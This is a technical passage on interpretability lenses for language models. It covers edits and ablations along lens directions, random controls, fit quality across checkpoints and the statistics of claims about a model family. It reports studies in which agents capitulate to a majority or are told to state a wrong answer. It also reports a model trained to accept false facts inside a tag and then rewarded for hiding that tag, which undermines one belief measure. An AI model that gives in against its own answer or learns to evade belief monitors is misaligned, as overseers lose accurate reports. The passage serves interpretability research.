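Gurnee and colleagues tested the directions of the logit lens, the tuned lens and the J-lens with both edits. On multi-step questions, removing J-lens directions changed the output, measured by KL divergence, about twice as much as removing the other lenses' directions. Swaps along J-lens directions also produced the new concept's answer substantially more often than swaps along the other lenses' directions, at all three model sizes.

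The ablation result is partly expected, because removing some of a J-lens vector should affect the output more than removing the same length along most other directions, even if the model doesn't reason with the concept. Ablations with different lenses may also remove different lengths, so a fair comparison should report the size of each edit. The swap result is better evidence, because sensitivity to the word "ant" is not enough to produce the answer 6.

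Anyone repeating the ablation also has to decide which positions to edit. The paper's text describes removing the direction at the readout position, but the results caption describes removing it at all positions, with an exception for poetry.

The lens that best recovers concepts may not be the best one for intervening on the model. On Sonnet 4.5, the default J-lens recipe was slightly better at recovering concepts, but blocking the gradients that pass through the choice of attention targets could make ablations more effective.

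### Good recovery and failed swaps on Pythia

Pythia-2.8B is the clearest case in which good readings don't lead to successful edits. Its J-lens did best on all six recovery tasks, but when Wang and Reid swapped J-lens coordinates on 80 two-step questions, the new concept's answer appeared on only 3 (3.8%, 95% interval 1.3 to 10.5%). None of those 3 was among the 19 questions that Pythia had answered correctly before the edit. The older lens, fitted on 16 prompts from another corpus, succeeded on 2 of 80, so the choice of fitting text probably doesn't explain the low success rate.

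Pythia's low competence explains some of this. If a model can't answer the original question, there may be no computation to redirect, and the model also has to know the answer for the new concept. Pythia answered only 19 of 80 questions correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers nearly all such questions, so Pythia gave the intervention far fewer chances to work.

A result of 0 out of 19 is harder to explain this way. Suppose that Pythia has learned only 24% of the new answers, and that for those the swap works 70% of the time, as it does on Sonnet 4.5. The swap would then succeed on each question with a probability of about 17%, and the chance of no successes in 19 questions would be about 3%. The 24% is pessimistic, since a model that has learned one country's capital has probably learned others. If Pythia had learned half of the new answers, the chance would be well under 0.1%.

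The choice of edit explains more. For vectors $a$ and $b$ of length 1, with $d=b-a$, the coordinate exchange is a reflection:

$$h'=h-2\,\frac{d^\top h}{d^\top d}\,d$$

If the activation already contains more of the target than of the source, this moves it away from the target. Wang and Reid compared it with two rules that move the source's projection onto the target, with $|\cdot|$ for absolute value:

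$$\begin{aligned}
\text{projection transfer:}\quad & h'=h+(a^\top h)(b-a)\\
\text{sign-guarded transfer:}\quad & h'=h+|a^\top h|\,(b-a)
\end{aligned}$$

The guarded rule always pushes towards the target, while the plain one pushes away from it if $a^\top h$ is negative. These are the results on 90 two-step questions, with edits to the residual stream across the middle half of each model:

| Model | Correct before editing | New answer with no edit | Exchange | Transfer | Guarded transfer |
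|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 19 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 2 |
| Mamba-1 | 20 | 1 | 7 | 10 | 5 |
| Mamba-2 | 25 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 12 |
| Mamba-3 | 27 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Nemotron-3.5 | 49 | 0 | 16 | 31 | 16 |

No rule is best on every model. On Pythia, projection transfer succeeded on 6 of the 19 questions the model had answered correctly, or 32%, but with so few questions the 95% interval is about 15 to 54%. The same directions failed on all 19 in the earlier test, which also used different prompt formatting and scoring. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from the earlier test that Pythia doesn't use its J-lens directions. It is still unclear why coordinate exchange works so much better on Claude.

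Recovery also doesn't predict which model is easiest to edit. Nemotron has the most successful swaps, although its J-lens beat the logit lens on only one recovery task. Nemotron also answers the most questions correctly, so competence may matter more here than readout quality.

Recovery and intervention results also disagree for Mamba-2's recurrent state. The state lens beat all three residual-stream lenses on every recovery task, but exchanging its directions produced the new answer on only 1 of 90 questions, the same as with no edit. Removing up to ten state directions at each layer and position left all 37 initially correct answers unchanged. But when the task was only to name a member of a category, guarded edits to the state put the chosen word among the top five outputs in 258 of 335 trials. The evidence so far suggests that editing these directions can change what Mamba-2 says without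 redirecting how it answers two-step questions.

### Steering the model when the lens shows nothing

Conversely, an edit sometimes works even though the lens finds no answer. A function vector is a direction that makes a model perform a task, such as naming a country's capital. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) calculated each vector by averaging the activations at the last prompt position over 15 prompts with worked examples and subtracting the average over 15 prompts without them. He then added a multiple of this vector to the activations on prompts without examples.

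Nadaf tested 12 tasks on six models. In 10 of the 72 combinations, adding the vector gave an accuracy above 10%, while the logit lens placed the correct word in its top ten for at most 10% of prompts at any layer. Only 3 combinations showed the reverse. One of the largest gaps was in naming capitals with the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, where adding the vector gave 88% accuracy and the lens peaked at 5.6%.

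A simplified tuned lens did no better, leaving 13 of 14 such gaps in place (this check counts 14 combinations instead of 10). It could rescale each coordinate and add a constant, but unlike a standard tuned lens, it couldn't mix coordinates, so it couldn't undo a rotation. Nadaf also trained it to match the final activation instead of the model's word distribution. The result therefore doesn't show that a full tuned lens or a J-lens would fail.

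Small neural networks trained on the same activations recovered the answer in 5 of the 10 original combinations, which shows that the activations contained information the logit lens missed. When the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B had to give a word's first letter, the logit lens recovered the answer 8% of the time and the trained network 91%. A control network trained on shuffled labels reached 35%.

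The gaps may still look larger than they are. The main lens scores come from prompts without the added vector, where the model may not have been about to answer. Steering also counts as successful if the answer appears anywhere in a few generated tokens, while the lens succeeds only if it immediately reads out the answer's first token. Nadaf also applied the logit lens after steering, and it still reached only 7.8% for Llama on capitals. The difference in scoring could explain part of that low score, because if the model writes another word before the capital, steering counts as successful but the lens does not.

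Lenses also reveal little about the vectors themselves. When Nadaf decoded function vectors that gave more than 90% accuracy, the top 50 tokens were mostly unrelated fragments. This is another reason to treat a failed reading as weak evidence that an activation lacks some information or that a direction lacks some effect.

### When the remainder carries the effect

Kawada and Kellis also tested whether the part of an activation that the J-lens can describe determines a decision. In their example, a tool reports 137 for $4\times28+15$, when the correct answer is 127, and the model has to decide whether to use the tool's answer. The acceptance rate is the share of items on which the model adopts the reported value.

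They approximated each activation with a small set of J-lens vectors and treated everything left over as the remainder. They then exchanged one part at a time between a run that adopted the value and a run that didn't. The table shows the acceptance rate on 60 items:

| Part exchanged | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.467 | 0.417 |
| Entire activation | 0.000 | 0.217 |
| J-lens component | 0.467 | 0.417 |
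| Remainder | 0.000 | 0.250 |
| Random subspace of the same dimension | 0.467 | 0.417 |

Swapping the J-lens component changed nothing in either model, while swapping the remainder had the full effect in Llama and 83% of it in Qwen. Yet the J-lens component decoded to words such as "but", "incorrectly" and "instead". From these words, a reader could reasonably think Llama was about to reject the tool's value, although it adopted that value on 28 of 60 items.

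Gurnee and colleagues found nearly the reverse on two-step questions. They averaged activations to get a vector for each intermediate concept and split each vector the same way. The J-lens component held only about 10 to 15% of the variance, but swapping it gave the new answer in 61% of 90 trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they held the concept's J-lens coordinates at their original values, the remainder's success rate fell to 6%.

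The two results are compatible, because Gurnee and colleagues split the vector for a named concept, while Kawada and Kellis split the entire activation. A decision about whether to trust a tool may depend on information that no single word describes. The J-lens may also work poorly for numbers. Number words were the least reliable category in one of Gurnee and colleagues' swap tests, and they never worked in 48 trials on either looped model in Wang and Reid's earlier study.

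Kawada and Kellis got the same result with anywhere from 5 to 200 J-lens vectors, which is evidence against another possible explanation, that the J-lens component had no effect because the edit was small. The result does depend on how they divide the activation. When they used the 25 largest features from a sparse autoencoder (a trained dictionary of directions), the features carried 75% of the effect in Llama, but the rest of the activation also carried most of it. The evidence therefore supports the claim that the J-lens component doesn't control this decision, but not the claim that the decision is impossible to interpret.

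### Controls for an edit

Any large enough change can disrupt a model, so each edit needs a random control of the same size. If the real edit moves the activation from $h$ to $h'$, the control moves it equally far along a random direction $r$:

$$h_{\text{control}}=h+\|h'-h\|\,\frac{r}{\|r\|}$$

Wang and Reid match the size separately at every layer and position. On Pythia, exchanging lens directions put the chosen word among the top five outputs in 242 of 399 naming trials, while three random directions did so in 3, 0 and 1. On the two-step questions, exchange succeeded 5 times out of 90, and each random direction succeeded twice. There were also 2 successes with no edit, so counting all 5 as successful interventions would overstate the effect.

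Ablations need similar controls. When Wang and Reid removed up to ten residual-stream lens directions from Mamba-2, 22 of its 37 correct answers stayed correct. Removing ordinary coordinates with a similar share of the variance left 22 or 26 correct, depending on which coordinates they chose. The 15 lost answers are therefore not good evidence that the lens directions mattered more to the model than ordinary coordinates.

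Three random directions give only a rough idea of how large an effect can arise by chance. If a lens direction beats all three, the p-value is still 1/4. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) uses 1,000 random draws to test attention heads in DistilGPT2, so its p-values can be as low as about 0.001.

Directions for other words are a stricter control than random directions because they come from the same lens. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) removed the J-lens direction for a false answer in Minerva-7B and counted 11 corrections. Removing a random direction, an unrelated word's direction or the true answer's direction corrected none, although the last of these disturbed the output as much as removing the false answer's direction did. Removing the false answer's direction also made the response worse in 3 of 25 cases, and the paper reports that its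 automatic grading of this step is unreliable.

Results should be reported both for all items and for the items that the model answers correctly without an edit. The second figure excludes questions where the model had no correct answer for the edit to change. On Mamba-2, coordinate exchange succeeded on 10 of 80 questions overall (12.5%), but on 7 of the 23 that the model had answered correctly (30%). Ideally, the test would also check that the model can answer the same question about the new concept.

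An edit's rule, layers, positions and strength can each change the result, so all four need to be fixed on development prompts. Doubling the strength raised the number of successes from 76 to 101 of 192 in a test on Claude, but lowered it from 12 to 0 of 192 for Mamba-1's recurrent state. Numerical settings also matter. Wang and Reid used 64-bit numbers for Mamba-2's state because 20 to 38% of the word pairs and layers had vectors so nearly parallel that a default 32-bit pseudoinverse would have treated them as one direction.

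Finally, researchers have to check whether the model outputs the edited word instead of the requested answer. After an edit from Einstein to Newton, the right reply to a question about the scientist's first name is "Isaac". With guarded edits to both the residual stream and the state, all four recurrent models that Wang and Reid tested replied "Newton". On Pythia, guarded transfer produced the edited word on 72 of 90 two-step questions and the requested answer on 2. Researchers should therefore classify each output as the requested answer, the edited word, the original answer or something else. On Mamba-3, guarded edits to the state alone produced the requested answer 16 times, while editing both the state and the residual stream never produced it and produced the edited word 74 times. Counting only how often the edited word appeared would have made the joint edit look better.

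## When fit quality supports a claim about a model family

The same coordinate exchange that redirected most of Claude's two-step answers redirected almost none of Pythia's, so a result on one checkpoint can't be assumed to hold for other models. A claim about a model family has to come from comparing checkpoints, but a lens can fit one checkpoint better than another. The checkpoint with the worse fit then seems to form its answer later, or to skip a step that it actually takes.

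### How a poor fit looks like a late answer

Suppose models A and B answer a question about a country's capital in exactly the same way. Both represent the unstated country first and the capital later, with equal strength at the same layers. Only their lenses differ, with A's preserving 70%, 80%, 90% and 100% of a concept's strength at layers 10, 15, 20 and 25, and B's preserving 30%, 40%, 60% and 90%. A concept reaches the top words if its reading is at least 0.3.

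| Layer | Country, true strength | A's lens | B's lens | Capital, true strength | A's lens | B's lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| 25 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

In A, the country appears at layers 10 and 15, and the capital appears from layer 15 on. In B, the country never appears, and the capital appears only from layer 20 on. If B were the larger model, someone could conclude that large models skip the intermediate step. Adding more test prompts wouldn't correct this, because the lens weakens the reading on every prompt.

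Wang and Reid first fitted a single lens to Ouro, a model that runs its 48 layers four times, using the final output as the target, as for an ordinary transformer. The lens returned punctuation throughout the first three loops, which would suggest that Ouro does nothing recognisable for three-quarters of its computation. When they instead fitted a lens to the end of each loop, meaningful content appeared from the second loop onward.

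### Making the comparison fair

Every model and baseline in a comparison should go through the same protocol, with the same fitting text, number of prompts, positions and scoring code. Wang and Reid used the same 1,000 prompts for Ouro, Huginn and Qwen3.6-27B, so the text can't explain the differences between them. In their study of Mamba models, however, they fitted Pythia's main J-lens on WikiText, while its tuned lens was fitted on the Pile, so the two lenses differ in both method and corpus. The older J-lens, fitted on the Pile, also beats the tuned lens on all six tasks, so the corpus probably doesn't explain the J-lens's advantage.

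Ouro shows that using the same protocol for every model doesn't guarantee equally good fits, so each model also needs to reach a minimum fit before it enters the comparison. For claims about intermediate concepts, that minimum should be set on a score for how well the readout recovers known concepts, because output agreement can be almost zero even for a usable lens. Wang and Reid accept a readout if it ranks a known word far above the middle of the vocabulary, where chance would put it, and if editing along the word's direction changes the model's behaviour.

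A single minimum for fit quality may not suit every model. *Silent Dissent*, a study of agents that give in to a majority, used two layer rules, and neither worked on all four models. Llama failed the first rule, and Gemma failed the second, which also required the readout to outperform the logit lens.

Both Qwen models passed both rules, so they can be compared under each. The score measures how much more often the original entity reached the top 100 than the control did, in agents that had given in. Under the first rule, it was 0.85 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.73 for the 27-billion-parameter one. Under the second, it was 0.82 and 0.22. In the larger model, the first rule had selected only one layer, near the output. Someone who used only the second rule could report that the larger model retains far less than the smaller one, even though the difference is small under the first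 rule.

A model that fails the minimum should appear in the results as unreadable with this lens. Counting it as a model that lacks the concept would repeat the mistake in the invented example. Leaving it out without saying so would also mislead, because the results would then cover only the models that the lens reads well.

Models that pass can still differ in fit. One remedy is to compare them at layers where their lenses recover known concepts equally well and are equally far from their targets. In the invented example, both lenses preserve 90% at layer 20 of A and layer 25 of B. But the country has nearly faded by then in both models, and the two layers are at different depths, so the comparison can't show in which model the country appeared first. Matching the fit supports claims about whether a concept is readable at those layers, but claims about timing need a good fit at the same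 relative depth in both models, which may not be available.

Another remedy is to use each model as its own baseline. *Silent Dissent* compares agents that gave in with agents on the same questions whose peers had agreed with them. Giving in reduced the reading to 0.89 of its baseline value in the smaller Qwen model, 0.52 in the larger one, 0.28 in Gemma and 0.06 in Llama. If a poor fit lowered every reading in a model by the same proportion, the effect would cancel from these ratios. With readings based on a cut-off, though, the effects of poor fit don't cancel as exactly. In a comparison between different sets of questions, moving the cut-off from the top 100 words to the top 500 raised the ratio from 0.45 to 1.09 in the larger Qwen model and from 0.35 to 0.79 in Gemma. Such ratios are therefore worth reporting at several cut-offs.

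### When silence counts

An empty readout is evidence that a concept is absent only if the lens has recovered a known concept of the same kind in the same checkpoint, at the same layers and position. Wang and Reid used such a positive control with a riddle about the country shaped like a boot. Before concluding that their map lost "Italy" between Ouro's second and third loops, they checked that the real activations in both loops contained it. The mapped activation had only about a tenth as much of the "Italy" direction as the real third-loop activation, and no more of it than of a control word's direction. Without the third-loop check, the same result could have looked like evidence that Ouro itself loses "Italy".

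In *Silent Dissent*, the lens score for the original entity was only 0.03 when Llama agents gave in. The same lens scored 0.48 when the agents had answered alone, and this positive control shows that it can read such entities in Llama. But when the researchers hid the agent's own earlier answer from the transcript, the score for agents that gave in rose to 0.25. The near-zero score is therefore specific to one kind of prompt and doesn't show that Llama loses the premise whenever it gives in.

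Another test from the same study suggests why. A coordinator told agents to state a particular wrong entity whatever they believed. The score for the original entity fell from 0.73 to 0.25 in the smaller Qwen model, and to between 0.00 and 0.04 in the other three. An agent that has been told what to say doesn't need to work out its own answer, so the lens may have nothing to read. A positive control can rule out a lens that can't read the concept, but it can't show whether the model dropped its original answer or never computed one.

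The concept can also be somewhere the lens doesn't read. Wang and Reid gave Mamba-2 a prompt about the northern border of the state that contains the Space Needle. At the words "its northern border", "Seattle" was outside the top 100 at every layer of the residual stream, but a lens on the recurrent state ranked it first at layer 28. In a question about the month whose birthstone is the emerald, "May" became readable in the residual stream near the end but never reached the state lens's top 100. Mamba-2 answered both questions correctly. "Seattle" was readable in the residual stream at the end of "Needle" and again at the end of the prompt, so someone reading only that stream would have missed the city only at the words in between. But someone reading only the state could have concluded that the model never computed "May".

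### Pythia, Mamba-2 and Nemotron

Wang and Reid's recovery scores are a good test of what a comparison between models can support. The residual-stream J-lens beat the logit lens on six of six tasks in Pythia-2.8B, three of six in Mamba-2 and one of six in Nemotron-3.5. It's tempting to conclude that the J-lens suits transformers and works less well on recurrent models. These are the J-lens's leads over the logit lens in the two models with detailed scores:

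| Task | Pythia-2.8B | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-step questions | +0.174 | +0.096 |
| Multilingual | +0.110 | −0.087 |
| Order of operations | +0.153 | −0.187 |
| Poetry | +0.045 | −0.020 |
| Association | +0.007 | +0.031 |
| Typo correction | +0.090 | +0.011 |

Several wins are too small to mean much. On Mamba-2, the J-lens wins typo correction by 0.011 and loses poetry by 0.020, so slightly different prompts could have changed its number of wins to two or four. On Pythia, the win on association is only 0.007.

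The number of tasks the J-lens wins also depends on how well the logit lens scores. The logit lens scores higher on Mamba-2 than on Pythia on all six tasks, including 0.449 against 0.214 on the multilingual task. The J-lens scores higher on Mamba-2 on three tasks and lower on three. Much of the J-lens's drop from six wins on Pythia to three on Mamba-2 therefore comes from a stronger logit lens rather than a weaker J-lens. Part of the logit lens's improvement may come from the number of layers, since the score uses a concept's best rank across layers and Mamba-2 has 63 layers to Pythia's 31. But the J-lens also reads these extra layers.

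These results support claims about the individual checkpoints. On Pythia-2.8B, the J-lens is the best of the three lenses for recovering these kinds of concept. On Mamba-2, the best lens for the residual stream depends on the task, and the logit lens is clearly better for order of operations. On Nemotron-3.5, the logit lens is the best one to start with, and it needs no fitting.

The results are much weaker evidence about architectures. Wang and Reid point out that their checkpoints differ in training data, size, tokeniser, numerical precision and ability. Pythia has 2.8 billion parameters in 32 layers, and Mamba-2 has 2.7 billion in 64. Nemotron has 52 layers and about 30 billion parameters, of which it uses about 3 billion for each token. It also mixes Mamba-2 layers with attention and mixture-of-experts layers. Any of these differences could affect the fit.

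The simplest architectural explanation, that the J-lens needs attention to work well, doesn't match the order of the results. Nemotron has some attention, so it should have fallen between Pythia and Mamba-2, but it did worse than both. Nemotron's size or training could have hidden the benefit of attention, so these three checkpoints are not enough to confirm or rule out the explanation.

A comparison with only one transformer also can't show how much transformers differ from one another. Other results suggest that they differ a lot. The tuned lens came last on recovery in Anthropic's tests on Claude but beat the logit lens on five of six tasks in Pythia. On GPT-2, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens in the replication described earlier, although that test measured output agreement. A gap between Pythia and Mamba-2 could therefore reflect ordinary variation between language models.

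Testing the effect of architecture would require several transformers and several recurrent models, matched as closely as possible in size, training text and tokeniser. Pythia and Mamba-2 are a reasonable start, because they are almost the same size and were both trained on the Pile. Adding other sizes from each series would show whether the difference between the architectures is larger than the differences within each architecture. Nemotron would need a separate comparison with a pure transformer of similar size and training.

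Wang and Reid's comparisons within each model provide better evidence for a general claim. They added the state lens's output to that of the residual-stream J-lens and compared the result with the J-lens alone. The sum did better on all six tasks in Mamba-1 and Mamba-2, and on five of the six in each of two Mamba-3 models. Both readouts in each comparison come from the same checkpoint, so differences in training or tokeniser can't explain the advantage. These results support the claim that the state readout helps on most tasks in all four Mamba checkpoints tested. Two of the checkpoints are variants of Mamba-3, so the four results are slightly weaker evidence than four independent ones would be.

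Wang and Reid's comparison of memory is harder to interpret. After a list of 80 words, the state lens recovered an average of 7.5 earlier words in Mamba-1, 6.7 in Mamba-2, 5.9 in Mamba-3 and 3.1 in Nemotron. The residual-stream lens recovered 2.1 in Pythia and 0.7 in Qwen3.6-27B. Transformers keep information about earlier words in the attention cache, which neither lens reads. The results therefore support a claim that the recurrent state contains readable earlier words, but not a claim that transformers remember fewer words, which Wang and Reid don't make.

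### When another lens changes the ranking

A ranking of models can also reverse under a different lens. *LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) studied visual tokens, the vectors that represent pieces of an image inside a language model. An image encoder produces these vectors, and a small network maps them into the language model's input space. The researchers connected several language models to several image encoders and measured how many visual tokens were interpretable. A token counted as interpretable if GPT-5 judged at least one of the lens's top five words to be related to the image. GPT-5 agreed with human annotators in 84% of 1,020 cases.

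Besides the logit lens, they tested a tuned lens and their own method, LatentLens. LatentLens has no fitted map. It stores activations for words in about 3 million image captions and looks for the stored activations most similar to the visual token. The table shows the percentage of visual tokens that were interpretable, averaged over layers:

| Language model and image encoder | Logit lens | Tuned lens | LatentLens |
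|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B and SigLIP | 7.1 | 8.9 | 62.3 |
| LLaMA3-8B and DINOv2 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 77.4 |
| Qwen2-7B and SigLIP | 10.8 | 7.4 | 74.3 |
| OLMo-7B and CLIP | 34.3 | 25.2 | 72.3 |

With the logit lens, the pair that includes OLMo looks almost five times as interpretable as LLaMA3 with DINOv2. With LatentLens, LLaMA3 with DINOv2 looks slightly more interpretable. The gap under the logit lens therefore reflects the choice of readout, and it doesn't support a claim that OLMo represents images in a more word-like way.

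LatentLens has an advantage here because words from image captions are more likely to describe an image than words from the whole vocabulary. But this can't explain most of its score. When Krojer and colleagues applied it to OLMo with CLIP, about 12% of visual tokens were interpretable after 100 steps of training the connecting network, compared with more than 70% at the end of training.

The tuned lens beat the logit lens by 1.8 percentage points on one pair and did worse on the other three. The gain is small enough to be due to chance. If the test used 100 image patches at each of nine layers, like the main experiment, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.3 points, even if all 900 judgements were independent. On OLMo, the tuned lens helped at early layers but lost 31 to 44 points at layers 24 to 31.

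There are two plausible reasons for the poor results. Krojer and colleagues trained the tuned lenses on about 1.15 million visual tokens, while the original tuned lenses were trained on 65.5 million text tokens. Each map for a model with 4,096 coordinates has almost 17 million trainable parameters, so the lenses may have overfit. The training target may also be wrong. A tuned lens learns to reproduce the model's final output, but the model's training on captions never rewarded a sensible output at the image positions. A lens could therefore reproduce that output perfectly and still reveal little about the image. Fitting the lenses on fifty times as many images would separate the two explanations. Until someone does that, the result shows only that a tuned lens can fail on visual tokens.

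The logit lens caused similar problems much earlier, when it kept returning the input token in BLOOM and OPT 125M. Belrose and colleagues found in 2023 that the tuned lens predicted text far better than the logit lens on BLOOM 560M, with or without the model's last layer in the readout, so the activations contained predictive information that the logit lens did not decode. Someone who compared these models with GPT-2 using the logit lens alone could have concluded that BLOOM and OPT keep copying their input until late in the network, while GPT-2 starts predicting early.

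The Pythia results show a milder form of the same effect. The models' perplexities differed less under the tuned lens, so some of the apparent variation between models came from the logit lens.

### Using one checkpoint's lens on another

Comparing a model with its fine-tuned version raises a different question, because the two are similar enough to share a lens. Write $h$ and $J$ for the activation and the J-lens map of the original model, and $h'$ and $J'$ for those of the fine-tuned one on the same text. If each model has its own lens, the readings before the final normalisation differ by

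$$J'h'-Jh=J(h'-h)+(J'-J)h'$$

The term $J(h'-h)$ comes from a change in the activation, and $(J'-J)h'$ comes from a change in the map. A shared lens leaves out the second term. This avoids the sampling noise from a second fit, but it also misses any real change in how later layers use the activation.

If fine-tuning changes only layers after the one being read, then $h'=h$ and the shared lens shows no change, even if the model now gives completely different answers. The shared lens can also show a change when the activation still has the same effect on the output. Suppose fine-tuning rotates the activations by a matrix $R$ and the later layers adapt, so that $h'=Rh$ and $J'=JR^{-1}$. Separate lenses give identical readings, since $J'h'=Jh$, but the shared lens gives $JRh$.

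A shared lens is the right choice for testing whether activations moved in a fixed set of coordinates, but each checkpoint needs its own lens to test what an activation makes the model likely to say. Petrowitsch and colleagues use the base model's J-lens as a shared lens to decode differences between that model and its fine-tuned versions. They use control models trained on the same prompts to separate hidden behaviours from ordinary effects of training.

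In 2023, Belrose and colleagues applied LLaMA 13B's affine maps to Vicuna 13B, using Vicuna's own unembedding. They concluded from the good output agreement that fine-tuning has little effect on the representations the tuned lens uses, so people rarely need to train a new lens for a fine-tuned model. But more recent fine-tuning can be much more extensive, and a lens can keep its output agreement while no longer showing intermediate concepts.

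The two Gemma lenses in *Silent Dissent* suggest that this loss can be large. On the instruction-tuned Gemma-4-E4B, the lens fitted on that checkpoint gave a score of 0.237 (95% interval 0.175 to 0.299) for the original entity in agents that had given in. The public lens, fitted on the base model, gave 0.105 (0.065 to 0.150). Both intervals are above zero, so either lens supports the claim that the entity is still readable, but using only the public lens would have shown less than half the effect.

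The two lenses may also differ in their fitting text and settings, so the checkpoint might not explain the whole gap. Results on the other models suggest that these differences matter less. Refitting Llama's lens on 100 WikiText sequences changed its score from 0.034 to 0.024. On the smaller Qwen model, switching the fitting text among dialogue, mixed text and WikiText changed the readings by about 0.02 or less. If Gemma behaves similarly, most of its gap of 0.13 comes from using the wrong checkpoint's lens. Refitting the base-model lens with the same text and settings as the other lens would settle this.

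*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* relies more heavily on a shared lens. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to treat any statement inside a special tag as true. They applied a lens fitted on the original model to both models and counted words such as "false" and "wrong" in the readouts. When the tag contained a false fact, the original model's readout had many such words, while the trained model's had about as few as it did for true facts. The paper concludes that the trained model doesn't seem to treat the fact as false internally.

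A lens that had stopped working on the fine-tuned model would give the same result. The paper includes a useful positive control, in which the researchers trained separate models on documents about a single false fact. In these models, the original lens showed words related to falsity when the tag contained a different false fact, but not when it contained the fact they had been trained on. The lens therefore still worked after that kind of fine-tuning, but the tag-trained models had different and broader training, so they need their own control.

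The closest thing to a control for lens fit is a comparison within the tag-trained models. Readings were lower than in the original model when false statements appeared in the system prompt without the tag, and near zero when the same statements appeared inside it. The checkpoint and the lens are the same in both cases, so a general loss of fit can't easily explain the difference between tagged and untagged readings. It could still explain why the untagged readings were lower than in the original model. Fitting a lens on a tag-trained model would test this.

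The researchers also warn about a final round of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for acting on the fact without mentioning the tag. This trained the model against one of their own measures of belief, which makes that measure harder to trust. The lens readings therefore matter more, because the training didn't target them directly. The lens would lose this advantage if someone later trained a model to avoid words such as "false" in the lens readout.

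The most informative design is to read both checkpoints with both lenses. Both lenses should be fitted on the same documents so that their sampling errors partly cancel. If the fine-tuned model differs from the original whichever lens is used, the choice of lens is unlikely to explain the difference. If the difference appears only when each checkpoint is read with its own lens, later layers may have changed how they use the activation, or the two fits may differ by chance. If it appears only when both checkpoints are read with the same lens, the activations may have moved without changing their effect on the output. Running the positive control on all four combinations of lens and checkpoint shows whether each lens can read each checkpoint.

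A transferred lens should work best when the rest of the network is unchanged. Huginn nearly meets this condition because it reuses the same four layers 16 times. Wang and Reid found that lenses fitted independently to different repetitions, at equal distances from their targets, had a cosine similarity of 0.9991. The lenses for a base model and its fine-tuned version may not be this similar, so their similarity needs to be measured for each pair of models.

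### Counting checkpoints

The sample size for a claim about a model family is the number of checkpoints tested. Testing more prompts on one model makes the estimate for that model more precise, but it doesn't show how another model would behave.

In the main results of *Silent Dissent*, the scores for agents that gave in were 0.85, 0.22, 0.24 and 0.03 in the four models, based on 54, 168, 120 and 485 cases. The average is 0.16 if all 827 cases are pooled and 0.34 if each model gets equal weight. Llama contributes 59% of the pooled cases because its agents gave in so often. If the four models were treated as a random sample, a standard 95% interval for the family average would run from about −0.23 to 0.90. Each model's own interval is far narrower because it measures only the uncertainty within that model. The paper rightly reports the models separately, since their scores differ so much.

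A family claim often says that a result holds in every model tested. Suppose a share $f$ of the family would fail the test. The chance that $n$ randomly chosen models all pass is $(1-f)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval for $f$:

$$f_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

If 4 of 4 models pass, up to 53% of the family could still fail. If 10 of 10 pass, the limit is 26%. Getting the limit below 10% takes 29 passes without a failure, and getting it below 5% takes 59. A single failure matters a lot in a small sample, and if 3 of 4 models pass instead of all 4, the limit rises from 53% to 75%.

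These limits assume a random sample of models, which researchers almost never have. They tend to pick models that are public, fit on their hardware and already have a lens file. Two of the four models in *Silent Dissent* are Qwen models, which probably have more in common than models from different companies. The uncertainty is therefore larger than the formula gives, for the same reason that a thousand tokens from one document carry less information than a thousand tokens from different documents.

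The cut-off for success also has to be fixed in advance. In *Silent Dissent*, the number of models with a sizeable effect depends on this cut-off. When the entity had to reach the top 10 words, the score was 0.12 in the smaller Qwen model and 0.00 in the others. With the top 500, it was between 0.21 and 0.70 in all four. Someone who chose the cut-off afterwards could therefore report either one success or four. *Silent Dissent* fixed its main cut-off on development data before running any tests.

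Researchers may be able to test every member of a small family, such as the sizes of one series, in which case they don't need the formula. For a large family, they can list the qualifying checkpoints and draw from that list at random. They should also report how many models they tried and how many failed the minimum fit, because a result from four readable models out of twelve is much weaker than one from four out of four.

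### What the evidence allows people to say

The table lists the strongest wording that each kind of evidence supports, provided the lens has already passed the computation checks and controls.

| Evidence | Permitted wording |
|---|---|
| A concept appears above its controls in one checkpoint | "The concept is readable in this checkpoint on these prompts." |
| A concept doesn't appear, and there is no positive control | "This lens did not show the concept." |
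| A concept doesn't appear, but similar known concepts do at the same layers and position | "The concept was not readable under conditions where similar concepts were." |
| One lens clearly beats another on held-out tasks in one checkpoint | "This lens recovers these kinds of concept better in this checkpoint." |
| Two checkpoints give different readings, but their fits differ or are unknown | "The readings differ, and the lens may be the reason." |
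| Two checkpoints differ at matched fit and distance, and both pass the positive control | "The concept is more readable in this checkpoint than in that one." |
| A fine-tuned model differs from its original under both models' lenses | "The readable content changed between these two checkpoints." |
| The result holds in 4 of 4 models that the researchers chose | "The result held in all four checkpoints tested," followed by their names |
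| The result holds in 10 of 10 models drawn at random from a defined list | "At 95% confidence, at most 26% of the models on this list would fail." |
| Several models of each architecture differ consistently, with similar size, training and tokenisers | "The difference is associated with architecture among models of this kind." |
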